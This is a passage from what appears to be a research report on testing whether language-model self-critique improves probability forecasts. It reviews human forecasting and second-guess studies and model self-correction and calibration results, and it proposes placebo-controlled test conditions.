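A before-and-after test has no earlier round, but a second reading of the first probability can do the same job. If p0 and p0′ are independent readings, the corrected slope is:

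covariance of (p1 − p0) with p0′, divided by the covariance of p0 with p0′

A tester with ten readings of the first probability can average five of them to get p0 and the other five to get p0′. The average of (2p0′ − 1)(p0 − p1) then also gives the excess movement without the bias.

After the correction, the models in the biochemistry study still overreacted on all the datasets analysed. This is consistent with the finding of entrenchment, because these models received new experimental results in each round, while those that He and colleagues tested had only their own reasoning to use, which is closer to self-critique.

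### Drift from repeating an answer

Probabilities can also shift in a predictable direction when a model only answers the same question repeatedly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had small models answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all earlier answers in context, and read the token probabilities of the options before each new answer. In an example with Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although the model had received no new information and written no critique.

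Part of the drift may come from the unusual instruction to give a series of answers. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama's accuracy was 78% when the researchers asked normally and 50% when they asked for a series. When they started the series with five answers that the model had given in separate calls, its accuracy returned to 78% and the drift shrank. But less drift did not always mean better calibration. On the same questions, the calibration error was 0.15 with one starting answer and 0.20 with five.

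Several rounds of critique in a single conversation could cause a similar drift, especially if the model restates its answer each time. The tester can check this by running the same number of rounds without critiques. If the probabilities drift just as much, the critiques did not cause it.

### What a pass or a failure supports

A pass means the test did not detect the predictable pattern it looks for. It isn't evidence that the model reconsidered. The tester should first check that the probabilities moved more than noise alone would move them, because otherwise the model may have passed without revising anything.

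A pass also means little if the test uses few claims. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for the first probabilities and 10 points for the revisions. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.05, a tester needs nearly 800 independent claims.

If a model fails the test by more than noise can explain, someone who knew the pattern could have predicted part of the revision. Either the first probabilities or the revisions are at fault, and the test can't show which. If some similar claims have known outcomes, the tester can use them to check whether the first probabilities were calibrated. If claims given 90% turn out true only 70% of the time, a negative slope may be a sensible correction. If the first probabilities were well calibrated at every level, the same slope is evidence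 of overreaction.

This check is impossible for questions with no right answer, such as many on ChangeMyView. A tester can still report that a model's critiques tend to strengthen whatever view it started with, and compare the slope with that after a placebo critique. If the real critique produces a much steeper slope, its content probably contributes to the entrenchment. But the comparison can't show that the original view was wrong.

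## How good human forecasters revise

The most detailed evidence on how accurate forecasters revise comes from people. In a long forecasting tournament, the best forecasters changed their probabilities often and in small steps, mostly in response to news. A model that criticises its own forecast receives no news. Experiments in which people reconsider an estimate without learning anything new are a closer parallel, but their results are less encouraging.

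### Small steps in a four-year tournament

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Over four seasons, participants made more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions about world politics. The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and changed their forecasts on at least ten questions. A question was typically open for about three months, and they could revise their forecasts at any time during that period.

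The study illustrates its three measures with an invented forecaster, who estimates the probability that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by May 1, 2020. The forecaster starts at 25%, later enters 25% again, then raises the estimate to 45% and then lowers it to 9%.

- **Frequency** counts the first forecast and every change, so here it is 3.
- **Size** is the average change, ignoring its direction. The changes are 20 and 36 points, so the average is 28.
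- **Confirmation** is the share of forecasts that repeat the previous number. Here it is one in four, or 25%.

The average participant made two forecasts per question, changed them by 20 points at a time, and repeated the previous number in 19% of forecasts.

The researchers measured these habits on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so luck on one set of questions could not create a link between them. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so always saying 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Their statistical model predicts a score of 0.36 for an untrained forecaster with average habits. The table shows the predicted score when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average and the other two stay the same.

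| Habit | Below average | Brier score | Above average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Size of each change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Forecasts that repeat the last number | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

More accurate forecasters changed their forecasts more often and by smaller amounts, and were slightly less likely to repeat a number. People who made small, frequent changes had an average score of 0.292, against 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones. About 85% of that gap came from discrimination and the rest from calibration.

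The size of a forecaster's changes is a stable habit, with a correlation of 0.79 between the two halves of the questions. Measuring it could help an employer pick out good forecasters before they have a track record. But the link between the size of changes and accuracy shrank by about three-quarters once the researchers took past accuracy into account.

The link between small revisions and accuracy may also depend on the kind of question. In 73% of the questions, timing mattered and the status quo held. On these, a forecaster should usually lower the probability of change gradually as the deadline approaches, and small revisions were clearly linked to accuracy. On the other questions the link was weaker and could be due to chance, although only 165 people had answered enough of them to be included.

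### Better revisions or better first forecasts

People who make small changes might be more accurate because they respond to news more sensibly. Or they might start with better forecasts, which need less correction.

Most of the evidence suggests that people who make small changes are more accurate because their first forecasts are better. People whose changes were one standard deviation smaller than average had first forecasts that were better by 0.12 standard deviations, but last forecasts that were better by only 0.04. If small steps were a better way of handling news, the advantage should have grown as the news came in. How often people updated had no link with the accuracy of their first forecasts, but those who updated one standard deviation more often than average had last forecasts that were better by 0.18 standard deviations. Frequent updaters also clicked on more news links, while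 people who made small changes did not.

Atanasov and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if each forecaster's changes had been larger or smaller. With changes 30% larger, the invented forecaster would go from 25% to 51% and then to about 4%. With changes 30% smaller, the forecaster would go from 25% to 39% and then to about 14%. The researchers then scored the last forecast on each question.

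In the simulation, the average score was best when every change was made 20–30% larger, but the improvement was only 0.3%. Making changes smaller worsened the score by up to 4%. Even people who made small changes would have improved by about 0.7% with larger ones. Yet their last forecasts scored better on average than those of people who made large changes, at 0.22 against 0.29. That difference is far bigger than any improvement from altering step size in the simulation, so step size can't explain much of it.

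The simulation multiplies all the changes by the same number, so it can't show whether some forecasters were better at choosing when to revise and in which direction. Better revision probably explains part of the advantage of people who revised often.

Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement on average, mainly among people who made large changes. This need not contradict the simulation, because their test counts every change, including those the forecaster later reverses, while the simulated last forecast depends almost entirely on the net change. The invented forecaster moved 56 points in total but ended only 16 points from the start. Excess movement can also come from correcting a poor first forecast.

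### What the training changed

At the start of each season, the researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to roughly an hour of training. It covered using base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combining sources and updating forecasts, but did not recommend small changes. Training improved accuracy by about 8–10%. Trained forecasters changed their probabilities by an average of 19 points per revision, compared with 22 for the others. They also seemed to revise about 15% more often, though this difference could be due to chance.

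Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller changes account for 29% of the effect of training on accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. They conclude that training led people to make smaller changes, which in turn made them more accurate. The second half of that claim is doubtful because the researchers assigned the training at random, but not the size of the changes. If people learned to start from base rates, their first forecasts would improve, and this alone would improve their scores and make their later changes smaller. The researchers offer a similar explanation, and warn that simply advising people to make small changes would not be expected to help.

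### Considering the opposite

A self-critique prompt resembles an instruction that psychologists have tested on people since the 1980s. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the Opposite* that many biases arise because people fail to think about possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. People assessed new evidence on social issues in one experiment and tested an impression of someone's personality in another. Some were told to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

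This suggests that a critique prompt should ask for something specific, such as reasons the claim might be false, rather than just ask the model to be careful. But the experiments measured bias, not accuracy, and in the first one people had new evidence to assess. The bias may also be less common than it seemed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that mixed evidence only occasionally pushes people with moderate views towards more extreme ones.

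Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it. A model's first probability might similarly influence its revision if the model can see it, but hiding that probability is still safer than asking the model to argue against it.

### Guessing twice

Asking people the same question again can produce a useful second estimate, even without giving them advice. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions such as "What percent of the world's airports are in the United States?" and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. Some people gave it immediately and others three weeks later. The second guesses were less accurate than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either.

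In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan. The table shows the average squared errors in both studies, in squared percentage points. The last column gives the best step size, which can be calculated from these errors because averaging two guesses is the same as making half the change.

| Study and timing | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Best step size |
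|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 0.38 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 0.43 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 0.45 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 0.40 |

In the replication, the average of the two guesses had 8% less error than the first guess when the second was immediate, and 10% less when it came three weeks later. The standardised effect sizes were small to moderate, at 0.40 and 0.34. Vul and Pashler had found that waiting roughly doubled the benefit over the first guess, but in the replication it made almost no difference.

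If both guesses were equally noisy, random variation alone would produce a best step size of 0.5. The results are all slightly below that, so they give no evidence that people noticed what was wrong with their first guess. Averaging may have helped only because some random error cancelled out.

### Assuming the first estimate was wrong

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested whether a form of self-criticism works better than a second guess. They asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Fifty of the students then saw their first estimates again, with instructions to assume that each was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether it was too high or too low, and give a new estimate. The other 51 estimated the dates again without seeing their earlier answers.

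Averaging each student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% in the self-criticism group (effect size 0.53) and by 0.3% in the other group (effect size 0.12). Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced the error by 7.1%. In the self-criticism group, the second estimates were about 4.5 years closer to the truth than the first, but this difference could be due to chance, so the clear benefit came from averaging, as it did with simple second guesses.

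Even that benefit over a simple second guess depends on how one measures it. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data and noticed that students who received no special instructions repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with 1% in the self-criticism group. The original measure was each student's median improvement, which can be zero when many answers are unchanged. For example, if three estimates stay the same and two improve by ten years, the median improvement is zero but the mean is four years.

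White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups, so the instructions made no difference. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied that people really are reluctant to change their answers, and that a measure of accuracy may reasonably reflect this. They accepted that the advantage depends on the measure. But if the instructions produce many more changes without reducing the typical error any further, the extra changes seem to achieve little.

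A newer experiment also found no advantage for self-criticism over estimating again. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) asked 285 people questions about animals, such as how long a red fox lives. Unlike the original study, theirs tested each set of instructions both with the first estimate visible and with it hidden. The average of a person's two estimates beat the first on about 52% of items after self-criticism, compared with 53% to 54% when people estimated again without it. A third group, which reasoned from two similar animals, did better than the self-criticism group on some measures.

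Seeing their first estimate made people much less likely to change it. Among those who simply estimated again, averaging the two estimates made no difference on 53% of items when the first was visible and on 24% when it was hidden, mostly because people had given the same answer twice.

Part of the self-criticism instructions may be harmful. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine experiments in which 8,465 people made two different guesses about survey results, basketball games or share prices. Some people had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before making the second. This made them more likely to give a more extreme second guess, for instance 80% after 70%. It reduced, and sometimes reversed, the benefit of averaging the two guesses for most questions, where the correct answer was not extreme, but increased the benefit when the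 correct answer was extreme.

Gaertig and Simmons explain how a forced choice could do this. Imagine that the truth is 55% and that someone's guesses vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the first guess is 62%, a fresh guess will probably be lower, and the average of the two will beat the first guess 64% of the time. But if the person doesn't know whether the first guess was too high or too low and picks a direction at random, the second guess will vary around 62% instead, and the average will beat the first guess only 44% of the time.

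### What carries over to models

Small revisions are a sign of skill in people, but they aren't evidence of skill in a model. A model instructed never to change a probability by more than five points would resemble the best forecasters on this measure without being any more accurate. A performed critique that hardly affects the probability would also produce small revisions. The tournament does show why the first probabilities need their own score, since a model that starts with good forecasts has less to correct.

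The findings on frequency and confirmation don't transfer well either. A forecaster who keeps entering the same number for three months has probably missed some news, but in a before-and-after test only minutes pass and no news arrives, so leaving the number unchanged may be correct.

The experiments on second guesses are more useful, although they concern estimates of quantities, not probabilities. They show that averaging a first and second estimate can improve accuracy without any criticism, so the tester should compare any gain after self-critique with the gain from asking again.

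The tester can also score the midpoint between p0 and p1. If the midpoint scores better than p0, the tester should check whether the midpoint between p0 and a probability obtained after a placebo scores as well.

The critique prompt proposed earlier includes a question about whether each fault makes the claim look more or less likely than it should. This is milder than forcing a choice about the whole estimate, because the model can report no faults or faults in both directions. Still, nobody knows whether the question pushes models towards more extreme probabilities, so the tester should try the prompt with and without it.

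Waiting three weeks between two estimates may help people because they forget their first guess. Testers have no reason to wait between a model's two probabilities, because a new call doesn't include the earlier answer unless they add it.

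## What self-critique does to models' answers and probabilities

Most experiments on self-critique record whether a model's answer changed, but not how far its probability moved. They suggest that models correct some of their errors but leave most in place, and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. The few studies that measure probabilities have mixed results. In forecasting, new evidence has helped much more than further reflection.

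### Whether models correct their own answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model tries to correct its first answer without outside feedback. The models struggled to do this on reasoning problems, and their accuracy sometimes fell. Some of the more hopeful results from that period may have come from weak initial prompts. Kacholia (2025) notes in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve* that critical reviews found many researchers had used such prompts, which made it easy for a second attempt to look better.

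Reasoning models have since learned to check their work as they go. In 2025, Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. Several of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had 685 billion. Another model marked each place in the working where an answer appeared, so the researchers could compare each answer with the one before it.

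Over 90% of the reflections left the earlier answers unchanged, including some wrong ones. For most models, fewer than 2% of all reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful self-checking was, because reflection can only correct wrong answers. Qwen3-8B's first answer was right 81.2% of the time and its final answer 84.7%, so reflection cut its errors by about a fifth. For the other seven models, it cut errors by 7% to 17%.

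The gains also varied by benchmark. Scores rose by 3.4 to 8.6 points on Olympiad Bench, but on AIME 2024, a set of harder contest problems, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1. Part of the gain may be measurement error. Human checkers accepted 94% of the extracted answers, and if the extracting model misread a correct first answer, then read the same answer correctly after self-critique, the model being tested would appear to have corrected a mistake.

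Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer. This shortened the output by 30% but lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points, so the checking did have some value. However, the models checked less on hard problems, where checking was needed most. Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per solution on the easiest set of problems and fewer than four times on AIME 2025.

Training on text with more reflection made two smaller models about 4 points more accurate, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Training them on more examples of successful corrections did not make them better at correcting errors.

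### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

A critique can help by repairing a wrong answer or do harm by spoiling a right one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measure the two effects separately. If A is the accuracy before self-correction, K the share of right answers that the model keeps, and R the share of wrong answers that it repairs, then:

accuracy afterwards = A × K + (1 − A) × R

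The test covered 11 models, the most capable of which was GPT-4 Turbo. On GSM8k, a set of school math problems, GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6% accuracy. After self-critique, it corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers, which added 1.5 points, but changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, which subtracted 3.0. Llama 3 8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1% because it had more wrong answers to begin with and corrected 44.9% of them.

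Rearranging the formula shows that accuracy rises only if:

R / (1 − K) > A / (1 − A)

The left side is the rate of repairing wrong answers divided by the rate of spoiling right ones. A model that is right half the time needs a ratio above 1 to improve, and a more accurate model needs a higher ratio. GPT-4 Turbo needed a ratio of almost 15 but had one of about 7.5.

A high confirmation rate is therefore a problem only when it includes wrong answers. If a model's first answers are right 81% of the time, a perfect critic would confirm all of those. Confirming a right answer can even improve the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model checks a correct answer and raises its probability from 70% to 85%, its score falls from 0.09 to 0.02.

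Yes-or-no questions make it easy to check whether a model's changes of answer are related to correctness, because changing a wrong answer always makes it right. On one such set, BoolQ, DeepSeek-7B-Chat changed 1.2% of its right answers and 1.2% of its wrong ones, so it was no more likely to change an answer that was wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 24% of its right answers and 59% of its wrong ones.

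But in these main experiments, Yang and colleagues only asked GPT-3.5 Turbo the question again, without having it write a critique. A model is more likely to change its low-confidence answers, which are also more often wrong, so just repeating the question can produce results that look like successful self-critique.

They then gave Llama 3 8B two other prompts, one that stressed confidence in right answers and one that told it to look for errors. The table shows the results on GSM8k. The last column applies the formula to the starting accuracy of 71.0%.

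| Prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 91.7% | 44.9% | 78.1% |
| Stress confidence | 93.5% | 32.9% | 75.9% |
| Look for errors | 77.7% | 47.9% | 69.1% |

Telling the model to look for errors corrected slightly more wrong answers than asking again did, but it also made nearly three times as many right answers wrong. By the same calculation, accuracy after this prompt was also below its starting level on the other two benchmarks. These results come from one small model from 2024, but a tester who had compared the critique only with the first answer would not have seen how well the model did when asked again without a critique.

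### Errors that survive reasoning

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, looked at how often a model keeps its first answer after reasoning in full. They asked two Qwen3 models to answer each question immediately, and then to solve it with written reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge, DetectBench, which tests the ability to piece together clues, and MuSR, which has questions about events in a story.

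| Model and benchmark | Right immediately | Right after reasoning | First errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 48% | 71% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, DetectBench | 56% | 68% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B, MuSR | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, MMLU-Pro | 59% | 77% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, MuSR | 63% | 66% | 59% |

Reasoning helped a great deal on MMLU-Pro and very little on MuSR, where the models repeated about three-fifths of their first errors. Shen and Yao think this suggests that reasoning can elaborate an error without supplying the evidence to correct it. But a repeated error doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer, because the model may lack a necessary fact both times, and when a question has few options, a second mistake will often match the first by chance.

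Models also favour whichever answer comes later. Shen and Yao took questions on which Qwen3-8B had reached one answer partway through its reasoning and a different one at the end. They asked it to choose between the two, without labels and in balanced order. It chose the final answer 98% of the time on MuSR and 95% on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 0% and 7% of the time, and its token probabilities for its wrong choices averaged about 100%. (The percentages suggest that there were only 34 and 41 questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right.)

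Length seems to explain part of this preference. Three other models, judging the same disagreements from the complete reasoning, also chose the later answer more than 90% of the time. When they saw summaries of about equal length instead, the figures fell to 70% and 62%. In a before-and-after test, p1 always follows more text than p0, so a critique could move the probability partly by being long. A placebo critique of the same length would show how much of the change comes from length.

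### Confidence after rounds of self-critique

A model's confidence in its answer can change even when the answer doesn't. Zong and colleagues measured this for four models, two of them trained for long reasoning, in the five-round experiment described earlier. In each prompt, they gave the model all its earlier responses, told it to look for ambiguities and overlooked points, and asked for a new answer and confidence level. The earlier confidence levels may have influenced the new ones because they were included in the prompt.

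The study used the AUROC and the expected calibration error rather than the Brier score. The expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The table shows results before and after self-critique for two of the models. ComparisonQA tests single facts, StrategyQA requires combining several facts, and MATH-Perturb consists of altered mathematics problems.

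| Model and benchmark | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ComparisonQA | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.628 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.612 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-Perturb | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ComparisonQA | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.598 | 0.602 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrategyQA | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.559 | 0.541 |
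| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-Perturb | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.274 | 0.271 |

Calibration worsened in all six rows, though by only 0.001 in two of them. Zong and colleagues report a slight improvement in mathematics, but that is an average over all four models, and these two models did not improve when prompted for their confidence.

The AUROC hardly changed, so self-critique did little to improve how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, the AUROC of 0.27 means the model usually gave higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones, and this hardly changed after self-critique.

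On factual questions, the two reasoning models were steadier than Llama and Qwen, whose confidence drifted in opposite directions. Zong and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning prevents erratic changes, but a model would look just as steady if its critiques had no effect on it.

Critiques were more useful when the critic had the right answer. In a second experiment, GPT-4o compared a smaller model's reasoning with a reference solution and wrote critiques explaining whether the model's confidence was too high or too low. The researchers then trained the smaller model on such critiques for about 2,000 questions. On StrategyQA, the calibration error fell from 0.226 to 0.179 for Qwen and from 0.261 to 0.176 for the DeepSeek model, and the AUROC rose for both. On ComparisonQA, where there is little reasoning to criticise, the training made almost no difference.

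### When reflection improves discrimination but worsens the score

Reflection can add information and still produce worse probabilities. In *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation*, Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested two older models, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B. The models rated conversations on qualities such as coherence and gave a probability for every possible rating. One prompt asked for the probabilities directly. Another asked the model to assess each rating, reflect on possible errors, and then give a final assessment and a probability.

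The table shows the results on a private set of 314 conversations, which supplied about 15,000 ratings.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.138 | 0.169 | 0.591 |
| With reflection | 0.256 | 0.301 | 0.697 |
| With reflection and adjustment | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.740 |

With reflection, the model became better at distinguishing right ratings from wrong ones, but its Brier score was slightly worse than a constant confidence of 50% would have produced. The adjustment in the last row is a fixed formula that counts nearby ratings as partial support for the chosen one. The probability of a rating one step away counts for half, and the probability of a rating two steps away counts for a third. The formula then divides the total by the sum of all the probabilities. If a model gives 60% to a rating of 4, 30% to 5 and 10% to 3, its adjusted confidence in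 4 is 60% + 15% + 5% = 80%.

This adjustment more than halved the Brier score without using outcomes or further criticism. Much of the damage from reflection therefore seems to have been to the scale of the probabilities, as with the model described earlier that sorts its claims well but revises their probabilities too far. A tester who looked only at the unadjusted score would have concluded that reflection was useless.

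Self-criticism may not have caused the better discrimination. A prompt that asked for a debate instead of a reflection gave almost the same results, with a Brier score of 0.256 and an AUROC of 0.700, so any longer deliberation may have worked. The model also produced everything in one reply and could choose a different rating under each prompt, so the scores do not compare two probabilities for the same claim. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated replies, reflection improved the average results without any adjustment.

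### Learning from past forecasts

Forecasters can also criticise their methods after they find out what happened. Kacholia had nine models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, forecast 87 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus in batches of five or ten. After each batch, the model saw the outcomes, its reasoning and its Brier score, then wrote a reflection and used it to rewrite its forecasting prompt. Kacholia then compared each model's first and last prompts on 49 other questions.

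The final prompt did not significantly improve any model's average Brier score. The score got worse in 13 of 17 combinations of model and batch size, improved in three and stayed the same in one. The only statistically significant changes were for GPT-4o-mini, whose score worsened by 0.061 with batches of five and by 0.041 with batches of ten.

GPT-4o-mini gave higher probabilities overall. With batches of five, its average rose from about 58% to 67%, although only 53% of the events happened. This shift can't fully explain the worse scores, although Kacholia attributes them to it. Raising every forecast by nine points would have added only about 0.017 to the Brier score. The rest of the increase must have come from changes that varied between questions and tended to add error.

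With only 49 questions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with batches of five, the estimated change was −0.002 with a standard error of 0.020, which is compatible with an improvement of about 0.04. The models also criticised old forecasts and applied the lessons to new questions, which is different from self-critique of a single forecast.

The starting prompt told the model to give an initial probability, consider whether it was too confident or not confident enough, think about anything it had missed, and then give a final probability. The thesis scores only the final probability. Scoring both would have shown whether this brief critique helped, without running the model again.

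### New evidence compared with another look

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when models return to a question after time has passed, with and without access to the news. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, made forecasts for 230 events from the betting site Polymarket at several dates before each event closed.

Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, like the one in the human forecasting tournament. Halving the averages would not make them comparable with the other Brier scores, because 190 of the events had more than two possible outcomes. A better reference point is 0.771, the score for giving every outcome the same probability.

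| Forecaster | Early in the event | Late in the event |
|---|---|---|
| Models without research tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
| Models with tools, starting afresh each time | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Models with tools and a notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Betting market | 0.597 | 0.438 |

Without research tools, the models did no better on average than a forecast that gives every outcome equal probability, and they did not improve as the event approached. Individual scores varied widely, from 0.650 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.896 for gpt-oss-120b. The prompt told the models to consider what would have to be true for the forecast to be wrong, so asking for self-criticism did not make up for the missing news.

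Only the models with a notebook revised an earlier forecast. The notebook held their previous assessment, the evidence for it and the open questions. In the other two settings, the models retained nothing between dates, so the fall from 0.670 to 0.606 is a difference between separate forecasts, each made with more information than the last.

Ye and colleagues used the number of newly dated items in other models' notebooks to estimate how much relevant news had appeared between two dates. For models that started afresh, the score improved by 0.007 from one date to the next when there was least news and by 0.071 when there was most. Models with a notebook showed a similar pattern. A model that rereads its notebook when almost nothing has happened is much like one that criticises its own forecast, and scores improved little in those cases. However, events may also become easier to predict in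 the periods with the most news.

Access to their earlier views through the notebook improved the average score for six models and worsened it for the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to benefit, going from 0.554 to 0.546, but it also gave usable forecasts more often with the notebook. Where it gave one in both settings, its score was 0.001 worse with the notebook. The clearest benefit was cost, which fell by a median of 24% for the five commercial models because they repeated less research.

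### Whether newer models do better

None of these studies isolates the effect of self-critique in the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent models they tested are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and *Forecast-Dojo* did not compare those models' forecasts before and after a critique. The closest experiments used older or much smaller models, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

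There is limited evidence on whether the ability improves with model size and training. In Shen and Yao's study, the model with 80 billion parameters repeated its first errors about as often as the one with 8 billion. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers to practice problems. The accuracy of first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

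More accurate models also have fewer wrong answers for a critique to correct. If a model is right 98% of the time, self-correction raises its accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 49 times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. A test of current models therefore needs questions that they often get wrong, or it will mostly measure how reliably they keep right answers.

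## Testing whether the revision depends on what the critique says

A model's Brier score can improve after self-critique even if the critique contains nothing useful. Asking a second time may help by itself, as it does with people. The added text also gives the model more computation before it answers. Criticism of any kind may also lead an overconfident model to lower its probabilities. To tell these explanations apart, the tester gets second probabilities for the same claims under several conditions.

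### The conditions

| Condition | What the model reads before its second probability | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again | Its original reasoning | Whether a second request is enough |
| Placebo | The reasoning, plus neutral remarks as long as the critique | Whether extra text is enough |
| Borrowed critique | The reasoning, plus a critique the model wrote for another question | Whether a critical tone is enough |
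| Own critique | The reasoning, plus the model's critique of it | The effect under test |
| Planted error | Reasoning with an error the tester inserted, plus the model's critique of it | Whether a known fault changes the probability |

Every condition needs the same request to reconsider. Each call starts with no memory of the others, so asking again without that request would only produce more readings of p0. The placebo and the critiques also need the same introduction.

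The placebo controls for the amount of text the model reads, but not for the work of writing a critique. To check whether looking for faults is better than thinking for longer, the tester can add a condition in which the model writes a second set of reasons, the same length as the critique, without looking for faults.

### An invented example

Suppose a model's first probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.240. The score is 0.232 when the tester asks again and 0.225 after the model's own critique. Asking again improves the score by 0.008, so at most 0.007 of the total 0.015 improvement is due to the critique. If the score after the placebo were 0.228, at most 0.003 would be due to the critique's content.

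These figures assume that reading a critique does not in itself worsen the score. If a borrowed critique worsened the score to 0.235, the content of the real critique would account for an improvement of 0.010, because it would also have offset that harm.

Detecting such small differences requires many claims. If the per-claim difference between two conditions has a standard deviation of 0.10, the formula given earlier yields about 1,600 claims to detect an average difference of 0.007 and about 8,700 to detect one of 0.003.

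### Making a fair placebo

A critique borrowed from another question can apply to the new one by accident. For example, "You have ignored how rarely such events happen" is a fair comment on many forecasts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat failed software calls, had a similar problem. Its placebo described the failure of another version of the same call, so it shared most of its wording with the call under test. The researchers suggest describing the failure of an unrelated call instead.

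They also checked the effect of length by padding a neutral message until it was as long as the real error message. This reduced their estimate of the content's effect from 2.84 to 2.43, so using a shorter neutral message would have led them to overestimate that effect.

The questions also have to be hard enough for a good critique to make a difference. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) trained models on relevant critiques, on critiques of unrelated problems, or on one fixed sentence saying the answer was wrong. On GSM8k, a set of school math problems, the three versions scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7%. The original model already scored 85.3%, which the researchers consider close to its ceiling, so this result can't show whether the critiques' content mattered.

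### Real feedback, placebos and fresh attempts

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) compared several kinds of feedback on failed computer programs. Three small models worked on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed, with four new attempts in each condition.

| What the model saw | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| The task only, for a fresh attempt | 26 |
| Its failed program and the real test results | 26 |
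| Its failed program and generic placebo remarks | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The real test results helped much more than the placebo, but models that saw those results did no better than models that started again without seeing the failed program. The useful information seems to have made up for the harm of rereading a bad attempt. The evidence is limited because the placebo helped more than the real results in a small separate sample, and because the feedback came from running the programs rather than from self-critique.

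A before-and-after test can include a similar comparison. The tester discards the original reasoning, has the model reason about the claim again, and asks for a new probability. If that probability scores as well as p1, the user could get the same benefit from a fresh attempt.

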